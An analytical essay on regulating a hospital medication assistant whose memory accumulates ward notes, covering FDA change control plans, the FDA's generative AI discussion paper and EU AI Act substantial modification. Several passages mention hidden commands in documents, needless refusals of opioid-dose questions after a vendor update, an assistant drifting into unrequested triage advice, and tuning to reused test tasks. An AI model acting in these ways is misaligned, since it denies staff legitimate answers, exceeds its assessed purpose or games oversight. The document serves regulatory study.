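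The guarantees depend on reasonably stable conditions. In a further simulation, the best-performing version kept changing. Average sensitivity was 68.7% under the stricter policy and 71.2% for the original version, so locking the original would have been better. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) designs approval policies for data that shift over time. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) studies error guarantees for an AI analyst whose decision procedure keeps changing and which can pass a case to a human expert. A hospital would need this kind of protection because its patients, guidelines and equipment all change while the assistant is in use.

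The FDA asks manufacturers to compare a modified device with both the original device and the last modified version. Using both comparisons is better than using either alone, but they can still miss a gradual decline. Suppose a device starts at 80% sensitivity, improves to 90% and then loses two points in each of six updates. It ends at 78%, although each update is within two points of the previous version and none is more than two points below the original. Applying the same two-point limit to every earlier approved version would have stopped the decline at 88%. The impact assessment must address the cumulative effect of the planned changes, but the manufacturer writes it before making any of them.

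As a separate safeguard, Section 515C requires a company seeking 510(k) clearance to compare its new device with the older one, called the predicate, as it stood before any PCCP changes. If updates under a plan have lowered the predicate's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a competitor cannot use 80% as its standard. But if updates have raised the sensitivity from 80% to 90%, a new device may only have to match the old 80%.

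The safeguard is also temporary. Once the FDA has cleared a later submission that includes the PCCP changes, the updated device can itself serve as a predicate. Small losses could therefore add up over several generations of devices, although the FDA would review each generation. The rule also doesn't govern successive versions of one device under one plan, where only the manufacturer's protocol limits any decline.

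### A draft plan for the ward memory

It is unclear whether the assistant's notes belong in a PCCP. A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and the provider can argue that saving notes is ordinary use. The FDA's definition of an automatic change also refers to changes in the AI model, which the notes do not alter. But changes to the ward memory have the features that the guidance associates with automatic, local changes: software makes them, they differ between sites, and they affect performance. If the provider chose to write a plan, it might look like this.

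| Part of the plan | What the provider could specify | What it could not settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Notes on units, wording and ward routines, but none on dose limits or new groups of patients | Whether a permitted note will make some answer unsafe |
| Scope and frequency | Automatic changes, separate for each ward, with at most ten notes a day and deletion after six months | How far the wards will drift apart |
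| Test data | Test tasks with answers from pharmacists, hidden from the developers | Which questions staff will ask once they are used to the assistant |
| Performance evaluation | 2,000 tasks per ward, with an upper limit on the failure rate below 1% | The effect of each note before it is used, unless notes wait for the test |
| Update procedures | A list of new notes for the ward pharmacist, and a return to the last approved memory after a failed test | An accurate description of each ward's version, if the memory changes daily |
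| Impact assessment | The risks of each type of note | The effects of notes in combination |

It is easier to list the permitted types of note than to enforce the list. The children's ward's note asking for doses in milligrams per kilogram concerns units and clearly fits. The kidney ward's note about rounding doses down looks like a preference about presentation, but it also changes the dose. A filter would have to judge how each note will affect later answers as well as what it is about. If the provider banned every note that could affect a dose, the memory would lose much of its purpose.

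Timing is a bigger obstacle. Under a PCCP, the manufacturer is expected to test a change before releasing it, but the assistant can use a new note in its next conversation. The provider could hold new notes back and test them overnight. At 2,000 tasks for each of 20 wards, it would have to run 40,000 test tasks a night for a system that handles 500 real tasks a day.

Even then, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only about a 79% chance of passing a test of this size, so the assistants on about four of the 20 wards would fail each night by chance. Larger tests would reduce these false alarms but cost more. Testing weekly or monthly would cost less, but a nurse's correction would take longer to have an effect.

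Pharmacists could not check all 40,000 answers for safety every night, so the provider would probably use another language model as a judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the PCCP guidance requires justified reference standards but sets no validation thresholds for such judges. If the judge overlooked a particular kind of dosing error, every ward could pass with the same fault. If the same tasks were reused each night, the provider could also gradually adjust the assistant to do well on them.

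The impact assessment would be the hardest part for the provider to complete in advance. It is supposed to cover how each change affects the others, but a ward with 300 notes has 44,850 possible pairs, and some risks arise only from three or more notes together. The provider could assess types of note instead, but two types that are harmless alone can be harmful together. For example, one note might tell the assistant to leave out routine warnings, and another to assume that patients have normal kidney function unless staff say otherwise.

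A plan for the ward memory would therefore mostly regulate how notes enter and leave the memory, and would test samples of the results. The FDA could review the rules for $g$, which updates the memory, but not each future state $s_t$. The plan would still achieve more than the ordinary 510(k) questions, because it would require the provider to test used memories and give it a reason to remove bad ones.

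However, legal risk might discourage the provider from offering such a plan. If the filter let through a note on dose limits, the assistant would contain a change that its plan excludes, and the FDA might regard this as a deviation. A provider that treats all notes as ordinary use avoids this risk, although its wards may use the same notes with fewer checks.

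## What is the FDA considering for generative and agentic devices?

The 510(k) questions and change control plans both work best when a manufacturer decides on a change before making it. On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked the public how it should regulate devices that can also change in other ways. These devices use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. Some are also agentic, meaning they plan and carry out several steps by themselves or use outside tools. The medication assistant would be both generative and agentic.

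FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper with no legal force. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and it sets no requirements for future submissions. The agency leaves open whether the ideas fit within its existing powers or would need new ones. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), many companies had expected draft guidance. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

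Decisions on individual devices may set the policy sooner, as Covington points out they did for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

### The device as configured

The FDA would assess the final device "as configured and intended to be deployed", rather than the general-purpose foundation model on which it runs. A good score for the assistant's language model would not be enough, because the prompts, tools and documents also affect the answers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency recognises that a device can change through its models, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and "other components".

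The ward notes would presumably count as another component. The hospital's guidelines might too, since a retrieval strategy is a way of searching documents, not the documents themselves. But "as configured" is ambiguous for a system that writes its own notes. The assistant starts with its provider's configuration and empty ward memories, and six months later it has more than 36,000 notes that nobody configured.

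The paper probably contains little about memory that persists between sessions. Neither law firm mentions it, and the most detailed summary, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared, doesn't either. All three could have left out a short passage, but they are unlikely to have left out a main topic.

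### A risk grid and ten kinds of test

The FDA would expect different amounts of evidence depending on where a device falls on a grid of how independently it acts and how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, such as a risk score for heart disease, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting without it. The potential harm is low for advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash and high for advice on adjusting a patient's insulin.

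A single device can move along the first axis during a conversation, starting with general information and ending with an instruction, so the FDA would judge conversational devices on realistic sequences of messages. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as less directive.

Memory could change a device in the same way over months. If a busy ward's notes include an instruction to give only the dose, without explanation, the assistant's answers become more directive even though its intended purpose hasn't changed.

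Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer would first run benchmarks, which are large sets of test tasks without patients. FDA officials compare this approach to the way doctors are trained and evaluated. Medical schools can't test a student on every possible case, and nobody can test a device on every possible question. The proposal has ten elements, of which these four bear most directly on state:

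| Element | What the tests would cover | Example for the medication assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Attempts to manipulate the device, hidden instructions, long exchanges that drift off its task, and needless refusals | A guideline document contains a hidden command |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewordings, the order of inputs, and long conversations | The dose changes when a nurse lists the same facts in another order |
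| Quantitative analysis | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions, and implausible values | The laboratory changes the unit for creatinine |
| Agentic conduct | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, and human checks before irreversible steps | The laboratory tool returns another patient's result |

These tests would catch several of the problems described earlier, including the laboratory's change of units. They might not catch problems with the ward notes, because they test long conversations rather than memory kept between conversations. The assistant could handle a 50-message conversation perfectly and still give a wrong dose in a new one because of a note from March. The provider could run the same tests with memories from earlier use loaded, but the ten elements, as Innolitics describes them, would not require this.

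The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic clinical conditions. The options range from testing on past patient data to a prospective clinical study, which the FDA says it might not need in every case. One option in between is shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a real hospital but staff never see its answers.

Shadow deployment would give the assistant real questions and show how it handles real patients. It could also let the assistant build up real notes. However, much of the ward memory comes from staff correcting or praising answers, and in shadow deployment staff do not see the answers. The assistant would therefore form a different memory from the one it would form in use.

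### Testing a changed device again

A device's scores from before it went on sale would be the baseline for later tests. After a change, the manufacturer would "re-benchmark" the device on the same capabilities and compare the results. It could also re-benchmark at regular intervals, even without a known change. A test every three months would suit the ward memory, because the test would not depend on anyone deciding to make a change.

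The result depends on which memory the tester loads. In the earlier example where ward memories accumulate harmful notes, the assistant's failure rate passes 1% in week 6 and reaches about 1.3% by week 13. If the provider then repeats the original benchmark with empty memories, it will again measure about 0.5%. Only a test on copies of the ward memories could reveal the increase.

Even the better test comes late. Between the sixth week and the thirteenth, the assistant would have given about 290 unsafe answers, rather than the 120 or so expected at its original failure rate.

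The FDA also suggests having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and monitoring for drift. Reviewing real outputs has an advantage over a benchmark here, because they already reflect whatever was in the memory. The agency asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. If a language model judges the outputs, the FDA would expect it to be as independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer as a human expert would be.

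### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The most consequential idea the FDA is considering in the paper is to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely once it is in use. Generative devices are hard to test fully in advance because their inputs are open-ended and their outputs vary, but MedTech Dive points out that these traits also make it harder to track declining performance in real use.

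Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests only one model version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted, and Innolitics expects any serious manufacturer to do it anyway. It concludes that the trade would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence. Innolitics sells the engineering and regulatory work that such monitoring requires, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

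The argument is strong when no test before sale could remove the uncertainty. The assistant's real ward memories do not exist until wards use it, so until then the provider can only simulate them. Refusing to accept any uncertainty about them would mean refusing the memory feature altogether.

The case is much weaker for failures that the provider could have found in advance. For example, a provider can test beforehand whether the assistant adjusts doses correctly for patients with poor kidney function. If it leaves this to monitoring, it saves itself the testing but exposes patients to mistakes that an ordinary test would have caught. A sensible version of the trade would require manufacturers to explain why they could not obtain the missing evidence earlier.

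Accepting less evidence at the start in exchange for monitoring also requires someone with the power to act on what the monitoring finds. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a device regulation specialist, suggests that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. Lenz also notes that checks under a manufacturer's quality system normally follow a design change, but a generative device may drift without one. If the FDA accepted less evidence and then lacked the power to demand monitoring data, it would have weakened its main safeguard without getting the monitoring meant to make up for it.

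### From internal records to prior approval

The FDA is considering a range of controls for later changes. Under the lightest, the manufacturer would only document the change in its own quality system, and under the strictest, it would need the FDA's authorisation first. A PCCP would lie between the two, because the FDA approves the type of change and the tests in advance. One of the paper's questions is which changes companies should be able to handle internally.

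Arnold & Porter identifies three sources of change in the paper: updates or retraining by the manufacturer, ongoing evolution of the model, and updates by another company that developed the foundation model. The ward memory doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because nobody releases it as an update and the model itself does not evolve.

Requiring prior authorisation for each note would be unworkable because it would produce 200 requests a day. Documentation is easy, since the notes are already written records, but a list of notes would not show how they affect the answers. A more sensible approach would combine prior approval for the memory's rules, as in the draft plan above, with internal records for each note.

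### When another company updates the model

Many manufacturers will run their devices on a language model that another company hosts. That company may update the model to improve ordinary conversations without considering the effect on a hospital product. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) cites refusal behaviour and version control as reasons this matters. After an update, for example, a device might begin to refuse questions about opioid doses that it used to answer correctly.

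The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls. A contract can require advance notice or let the manufacturer stay on a fixed version. But a fixed version is only a temporary solution if its developer eventually withdraws it.

As a technical control, Innolitics proposed in 2024 that manufacturers repeat a performance test every night to catch unannounced model changes. Such a test should start with the same memory contents each time. Otherwise, the manufacturer would not know whether a worse score came from a new model or from notes added to memory that day.

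The FDA also proposes a voluntary "foundation model device master file". A model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model, and device manufacturers could refer to it in their own submissions with the developer's permission. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its guardrails, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. This would help manufacturers, who often cannot get this information themselves, and the FDA would not have to review the same facts again for each device.

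A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. A developer might take part to attract medical customers, but one whose main business is elsewhere could reasonably decide that the paperwork is not worth the effort. Even a complete file would mainly cover the model, so it would help with changes to the weights but not with changes to notes, guidelines or laboratory software.

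### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the most detailed is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, model developers and health systems, supports the risk grid in principle. But it objects to using the grid to decide a device's approval route, because existing law already settles that.

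The Chamber also fears that if a slightly more directive device faced much heavier requirements, companies would design their products to stay just below that boundary on the grid instead of reducing the actual risk. It therefore wants objective criteria with worked examples, and requirements that increase gradually. It does not want the FDA to assume that a device is riskier just because patients use it. It argues that a tool that collects points to discuss at a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately.

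The federation's other main objection is to the idea of general "competency". It would prefer tests of specific tasks under the intended conditions of use, which show where a device is and isn't reliable. Task-specific testing fits the evidence on mutable state better than the comparison with doctors does. A hospital assumes that a doctor who passes an exam will still be competent after six months on a ward, but the memory experiments described earlier give little reason to assume this of an AI system. The tests would still have to specify the system's memory.

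Groups representing hospitals and other healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This argument is convincing for the model and the software, which a hospital pharmacist cannot realistically test.

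It is less convincing for the ward memory, because the hospital's staff create it and the provider may have no right to read notes that contain patient data. A developer could hardly be responsible for notes it cannot see. The hospital would at least have to run the developer's tests on its own copies of the notes and report the results. The FDA has not yet taken a position and has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies.

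The American Medical Association has called for oversight in proportion to risk that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Few of the other groups would disagree, but this does not settle who should monitor a device. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients also filed comments. They have the most at stake in the proposed trade, because any failure that the FDA leaves to monitoring will reach some of them before monitoring detects it.

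Disagreement about the FDA's powers predates the paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated approval routes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The comparison with doctors has since led some legal experts to question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

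### What the FDA has cleared so far

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has already cleared a generative device. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But in June 2026 UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

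On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin (K253281; FDA, 2025). Patients can report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses to the UpDoc Agent by voice or chat. A separate calculation then determines the next dose from a treatment plan that the patient's clinician has set. By default, this calculation can change a dose by at most 20%. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

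Neither the clearance letter and summary nor FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions generative AI or a language model. The evidence that UpDoc contains a language model is the company's announcement. Innolitics infers in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* that the model turns the conversation into structured facts and passes them to the clinician's protocol.

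If that is right, both reports can be true. The FDA has cleared a device with a language model in it, but the model does not decide the dose. The clearance is therefore weak support for the medication assistant, whose model writes the medical advice.

UpDoc also has mutable state, since past readings and doses affect the next recommendation. But this state is mostly numbers and other structured entries, which the calculation uses in a fixed way. For the clearance, the company tested the software, its cybersecurity and its usability, but did no clinical testing.

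UpDoc's PCCP shows how much the FDA's acceptance depends on this fixed calculation. It covers five kinds of change, including new insulin products, additional languages and new ways to enter data. Every changed version must pass 100% of its software tests, convert units without error and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same data always give the same dose. A language model that picks its words partly at random could not be relied on to give the same answer to the same input.

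None of the five categories mentions replacing the language model. If UpDoc's model changed, the company would have to decide under the ordinary rules whether the change needed a new submission. The conversation can still affect the dose. If a new model recorded "one eighteen" as a blood sugar of 180 instead of 118, the calculation would follow the clinician's plan correctly but use a high reading instead of a normal one.

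## When does EU law treat a changed AI system as a new one?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. The FDA is still consulting on devices that change in use. The EU rule works reasonably well when someone releases an update or installs a tool, but it can be read in at least three ways when applied to the medication assistant's ward notes.

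### When the rules start to apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacted the Digital Omnibus, left the definition of substantial modification unchanged. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which include the assistant.

The Omnibus also clarified a grace period that may affect the assistant more than the dates do. If at least one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A version of the assistant launched in July 2028 could therefore reach new hospitals in 2029 without an AI Act assessment. Its ward memories could keep growing, because a new note arguably changes the memory's contents but not its design.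 The provider would also have a reason to delay improvements that count as design changes. For systems meant for public authorities, which might include public hospitals, the original Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification but sets no date, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The Commission does not appear to have published them yet, and IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments, lists them as in preparation. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, according to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*.

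### The articles that deal with change

The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act mentions "adaptiveness after deployment" only as a possibility, so the Act covers systems whether or not they adapt. Recital 12 describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change during use, and Nannini and colleagues read the phrase as including accumulated memory. Even if they are right, their reading only brings the assistant under the Act and doesn't determine when it needs a new assessment.

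The main test is in Article 3(23), which defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. A planned change is therefore not a substantial modification, even if it turns out badly, and the provider does not need to have the system assessed again as a new one. The system must still meet the requirements, so the provider has to correct any fault, and a notified body can suspend the certificate.

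Article 43(4) imposes that duty even if the modified system "continues to be used by the current deployer", in the wording reproduced by myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. The article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider pre-determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

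Article 15(4) also requires providers of these systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations, and to deal with any such feedback loops. The ward memory can easily create one, for example when the assistant saves a nurse's approval of a hasty answer.

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation, reads the Omnibus as applying Article 72 to Annex I systems from 2 August 2026, two years before those systems must meet the requirements being monitored. This reading is doubtful, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

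Article 25 determines who is responsible after a change. A hospital or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. So does anyone who gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs.

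### A decision procedure

For a high-risk system already in use, these articles amount to five questions:

1. Has the AI system itself changed? If not, there is no substantial modification.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, no new assessment is necessary. For a system that learns, Article 43(4) describes what such planning involves.
3. Does the change affect compliance with the high-risk requirements?
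4. Does it modify the intended purpose?
5. If the answer to question 3 or 4 is yes, who made the change? That party is now the provider and must obtain a new assessment.

The table applies these questions to three changes in the medication assistant.

| Question | Six months of ward notes | The hospital adds a tool that orders drugs | Staff begin asking which patient to treat first |
|---|---|---|---|
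| Has the system changed? | Disputed | Yes | No, if only the questions changed |
| Did the provider foresee it? | It foresaw the memory but not the contents | No, unless its documentation covers the tool | Perhaps, as a likely misuse |
| Does it affect compliance? | Yes, if the failure rate passes the declared 1% | Very probably | Unknown, because nobody has tested this use |
| Does it modify the purpose? | Usually not | Probably, from advising to ordering | Only if the provider or hospital adopts the new use |
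| Likely result | Depends on the reading | A new system, with the hospital as provider | Misuse of the same system |

Question 3 is hard to answer because the Act and its recital word the test differently. Under Article 3(23), the change must affect compliance, but the Act's explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, covers any change that "may affect" it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests asking whether a change significantly affects performance, bias or robustness. Suppose the assistant's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. It still meets the declared limit of 1%, so on a narrow reading its compliance is unaffected. The answer could be different under the recital, because the margin between the failure rate and the limit has shrunk by more than half.

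Two versions of a system can also behave differently despite having the same failure rate, since each can fail 0.5% of the time on different questions. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, therefore propose comparing answers question by question as well as overall abilities. Their paper, written for the Commission's research service, covers AI models, not whole systems. They set no threshold for classing a modified model as new, because they regard that as a policy choice.

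The provider may also lack the evidence to answer question 3. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is for companies that build on another firm's model to get the technical information they need, before and during use.

### A tool added by the hospital

Suppose the hospital's IT staff connect the assistant to the pharmacy's ordering system, so that it can order drugs without a doctor's signature. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and this change removes the check that the original assessment relied on. Unless the original provider had planned for the change, the hospital has substantially modified the assistant and become its provider. The hospital would then need its own technical documentation and an assessment by a notified body.

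Hospital IT staff might not expect that result, and the original provider might not hear of it. Schnurr finds that a third party has no direct duty to tell the original provider about a modification. The original provider could therefore keep treating the hospital's monitoring data as evidence about its own product, even though the data now come from a different one.

A tool that only displays a patient's recorded allergies is a less clear case. Nannini and colleagues count an agent's choice from a documented list of tools that the provider has tested as normal operation. But testing each tool separately is not enough, because $k$ tools used over $n$ steps allow up to $k^n$ sequences. With two tools and ten steps there are 1,024 sequences, and a third tool raises the number to 59,049. Many would be harmless or absurd, but the provider could not test them all.

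### A use that drifts

Suppose nurses in the emergency department begin asking the assistant which of several patients to treat first. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so staff don't modify that purpose just by asking new questions. The hospital may be breaching its duty to follow the instructions, but legally the assistant is still the same system.

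The answer changes if someone adopts the new use. If the hospital's management includes the assistant in its triage procedure, there is a good case that the hospital has modified the purpose and become the provider. If the company's sales staff present triage as a benefit, the company has probably modified the purpose itself. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer does not help a provider whose examples promote the excluded use, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

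It is also unclear how far a purpose can expand before it becomes a different one. Schnurr imagines a retailer whose AI system was assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion and to analyse candidates' videos, the modification is probably substantial. If the retailer only extends the system to every job it advertises, the answer is uncertain.

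The rule is weakest when drift is gradual and nobody adopts the change. The ward notes could even encourage such drift. After saving a few preferences about urgent cases, the assistant might start to suggest an order of treatment without being asked. Schnurr describes a similar problem with general-purpose agents, whose real purpose can emerge from their own behaviour rather than from anyone's decision. The draft guidelines may help a little in classifying such agents, since the law firm Arthur Cox reports that they extend to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. But they would not identify when an agent's purpose changed or who changed it.

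### Three readings of a growing memory

The provider will prefer to call memory growth the foreseen operation of an unchanged product, as it could in the US. Nannini and colleagues support part of this argument, since they regard learning within a session and document retrieval as normal operation if the provider foresaw, tested and documented both and assessed their risks. But they classify memory that persists between sessions and gradually shifts an agent's behaviour separately, as "emergent behavioral drift". A provider that tested the system only with empty memory can't show that it assessed the effects of accumulated memory.

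On another reading, the growing memory does change the assistant, but the provider pre-determined the change. This reading fits the facts better, because staff get different answers as the notes accumulate. It also requires more of the provider, which must have described and assessed those changes in advance.

On the strictest reading, the notes amount to an unassessed modification. Nobody examined the memory that now exists, and once it pushes the failure rate above 1%, compliance is affected. But this modification has no date and no obvious author. If the hospital is the author because its staff dictated the notes, a few remarks by nurses could make it the provider of a medical device. It makes more sense to hold the company responsible, because it designed the software that determines what is saved.

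The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding handbook on EU product law, has a test for software changes, but it does not settle the matter either. A changed product counts as new if three conditions are met: the change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the risk assessment did not anticipate; the hazard changes or the risk increases; and someone makes the product available or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues object that this test suits separate updates, and that it is unclear whether a system that changes gradually while in use has been made available again. Article 43(4) largely answers the objection about availability for AI systems, because it applies even if the current deployer simply keeps using the system. Their broader point still holds, because there is no particular moment at which to apply the test to a system that changes continuously.

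The most workable answer combines the readings. Memory growth counts as foreseen or pre-determined while its effects stay within the range the provider tested, and as an unassessed modification once they go beyond it. Schnurr takes a similar view of systems that learn, whose changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. For the assistant, the provider would test it before launch with realistic examples of the memory it would build up in use, and state the highest acceptable failure rate for each ward.

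Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. This would suit the 36,000 notes well, because no single note has to be important. Schnurr offers the check only as a possible backstop, to be weighed against its cost, and wants routine changes to stay outside the rule. Companies that would benefit from that approach, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, though the paper states that its conclusions are independent.

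### Does saving notes count as learning?

Recital 128 explains "learn" as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and does not mention weights or training. When the children's ward asks for doses in milligrams per kilogram and the assistant complies from then on, it has learned on the plain wording of the recital, because it has automatically adapted how it carries out a function.

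The broader reading seems stronger because the recital describes what the system does rather than how it does it, but there is a respectable case against it. Nannini and colleagues use "continuous learning" for systems that update their weights, train further on user interactions or otherwise change how they make decisions. The notes leave the model unchanged, and the Omnibus's technology codes suggest that the drafters were thinking of retraining.

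The provider might prefer that the assistant's memory not count as learning. It could then rely on Article 3(23), which requires only that it foresaw or planned the change, and it would have no duty to control feedback loops under Article 15(4). If memory does count as learning, a clear exemption is available, but to qualify the provider must pre-determine the change and its effect on performance, which is arguably harder. This outcome protects patients better, because the main risks of the ward notes include the feedback loops that Article 15(4) covers.

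### Is a forecast of change enough?

A provider that writes in its technical documentation that "the assistant adapts to the preferences of each ward" has foreseen change but hardly pre-determined it. Article 43(4) covers changes to the system and its performance, and the recital also requires the provider to have assessed them. The quoted sentence gives no information about performance, so a notified body has nothing to assess.

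A stronger description would be much like the draft change control plan for the FDA, with limits on the notes and a maximum failure rate for each ward. The provider would commit to keeping the results within limits that someone can check, without having to predict the contents of any ward's memory.

It is doubtful that anyone can guarantee such limits in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered bounding how much a model's behaviour can change with a given amount of further training, but they knew of no technique for doing so and were sceptical that one would arrive soon. Their doubt concerns weights. Written notes are easier to control because people can read, cap and delete them, but nobody can calculate a ward's future failure rate from a list of permitted topics either. The provider would have to keep measuring that rate, and the exemption would depend more on this commitment than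 on a forecast.

Schnurr points out that providers choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment, which affects how much re-assessment they and their customers face later. This encourages providers to describe future changes vaguely and generously. In the assistant's case, a notified body can reject such a description. But most Annex III providers assess their own systems, so they would be the first to judge their own descriptions.

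### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

Nannini and colleagues are much stricter about high-risk agents. They argue that a provider cannot lawfully put such an agent on the EU market at present if it can't trace how the agent's behaviour drifts. The Act's requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring all assume that the provider can show that the system remains within the limits of its assessment, which a provider can't do unless it can detect when the system leaves those limits.

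They trace the problem to how companies build agents. A provider that cannot save and replay an agent's tools, memory and rules from a given moment cannot tell ordinary variation from a real shift in the agent's behaviour. At a minimum, they would have the provider save versions of this state at set intervals, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, and investigate whenever a measure passes a threshold. The provider would also need a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets the definition in Article 3(23).

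The paper appeared in April 2026 and treated the requirements as already binding. The Omnibus has since postponed them, so the paper's conclusion about the present is out of date. Its argument will hold again when the requirements start to apply, for systems that the grace period does not cover.

The technical claim is also somewhat too strong, because a provider can detect a change in the overall failure rate without saving any state, if someone reviews the answers. Over ten days and 5,000 tasks, the assistant would be expected to give 25 unsafe answers at a rate of 0.5% and 80 at 1.6%, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The provider does need saved versions to find out which notes caused the increase, and to prove later what information the assistant had when it gave a particular answer. Without them, the provider might not know how to bring the assistant back within the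 permitted range.

The argument therefore rules out only those agents with memory whose providers neither review enough outputs nor keep usable records of state. The assistant could be one of these if its provider is not allowed to see the ward notes, unless the hospital stores the saved versions and runs the comparisons.

### What the draft standards leave out

Companies usually show compliance with EU product law by following harmonised standards. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

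According to Nannini and colleagues, only the draft on quality management (prEN 18286) had completed its public enquiry by early 2026. The other main drafts had not entered theirs, and the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. In July, the Omnibus still gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

Finished standards may not help the assistant's provider much. Nannini and colleagues find that the drafts cover some risks of agents, such as excessive access rights, but leave three gaps:

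- **Accumulated state:** memory that persists between sessions and moves the system away from the behaviour that someone assessed.
- **Dynamic tool discovery:** an agent that finds and connects to tools outside its original list.
- **Multi-agent orchestration:** agents that delegate work to one another, so that responsibility passes along a chain.

A provider could follow every standard and still have no presumption of conformity for the risk that its ward notes create. It would need its own technical specifications and would have to persuade the notified body that they were good enough. Outsiders can't easily check this finding, because most of the drafts are confidential and the paper describes only their general scope. Nannini and colleagues used drafts from January 2026, and the standards bodies could have filled some of the gaps since then.

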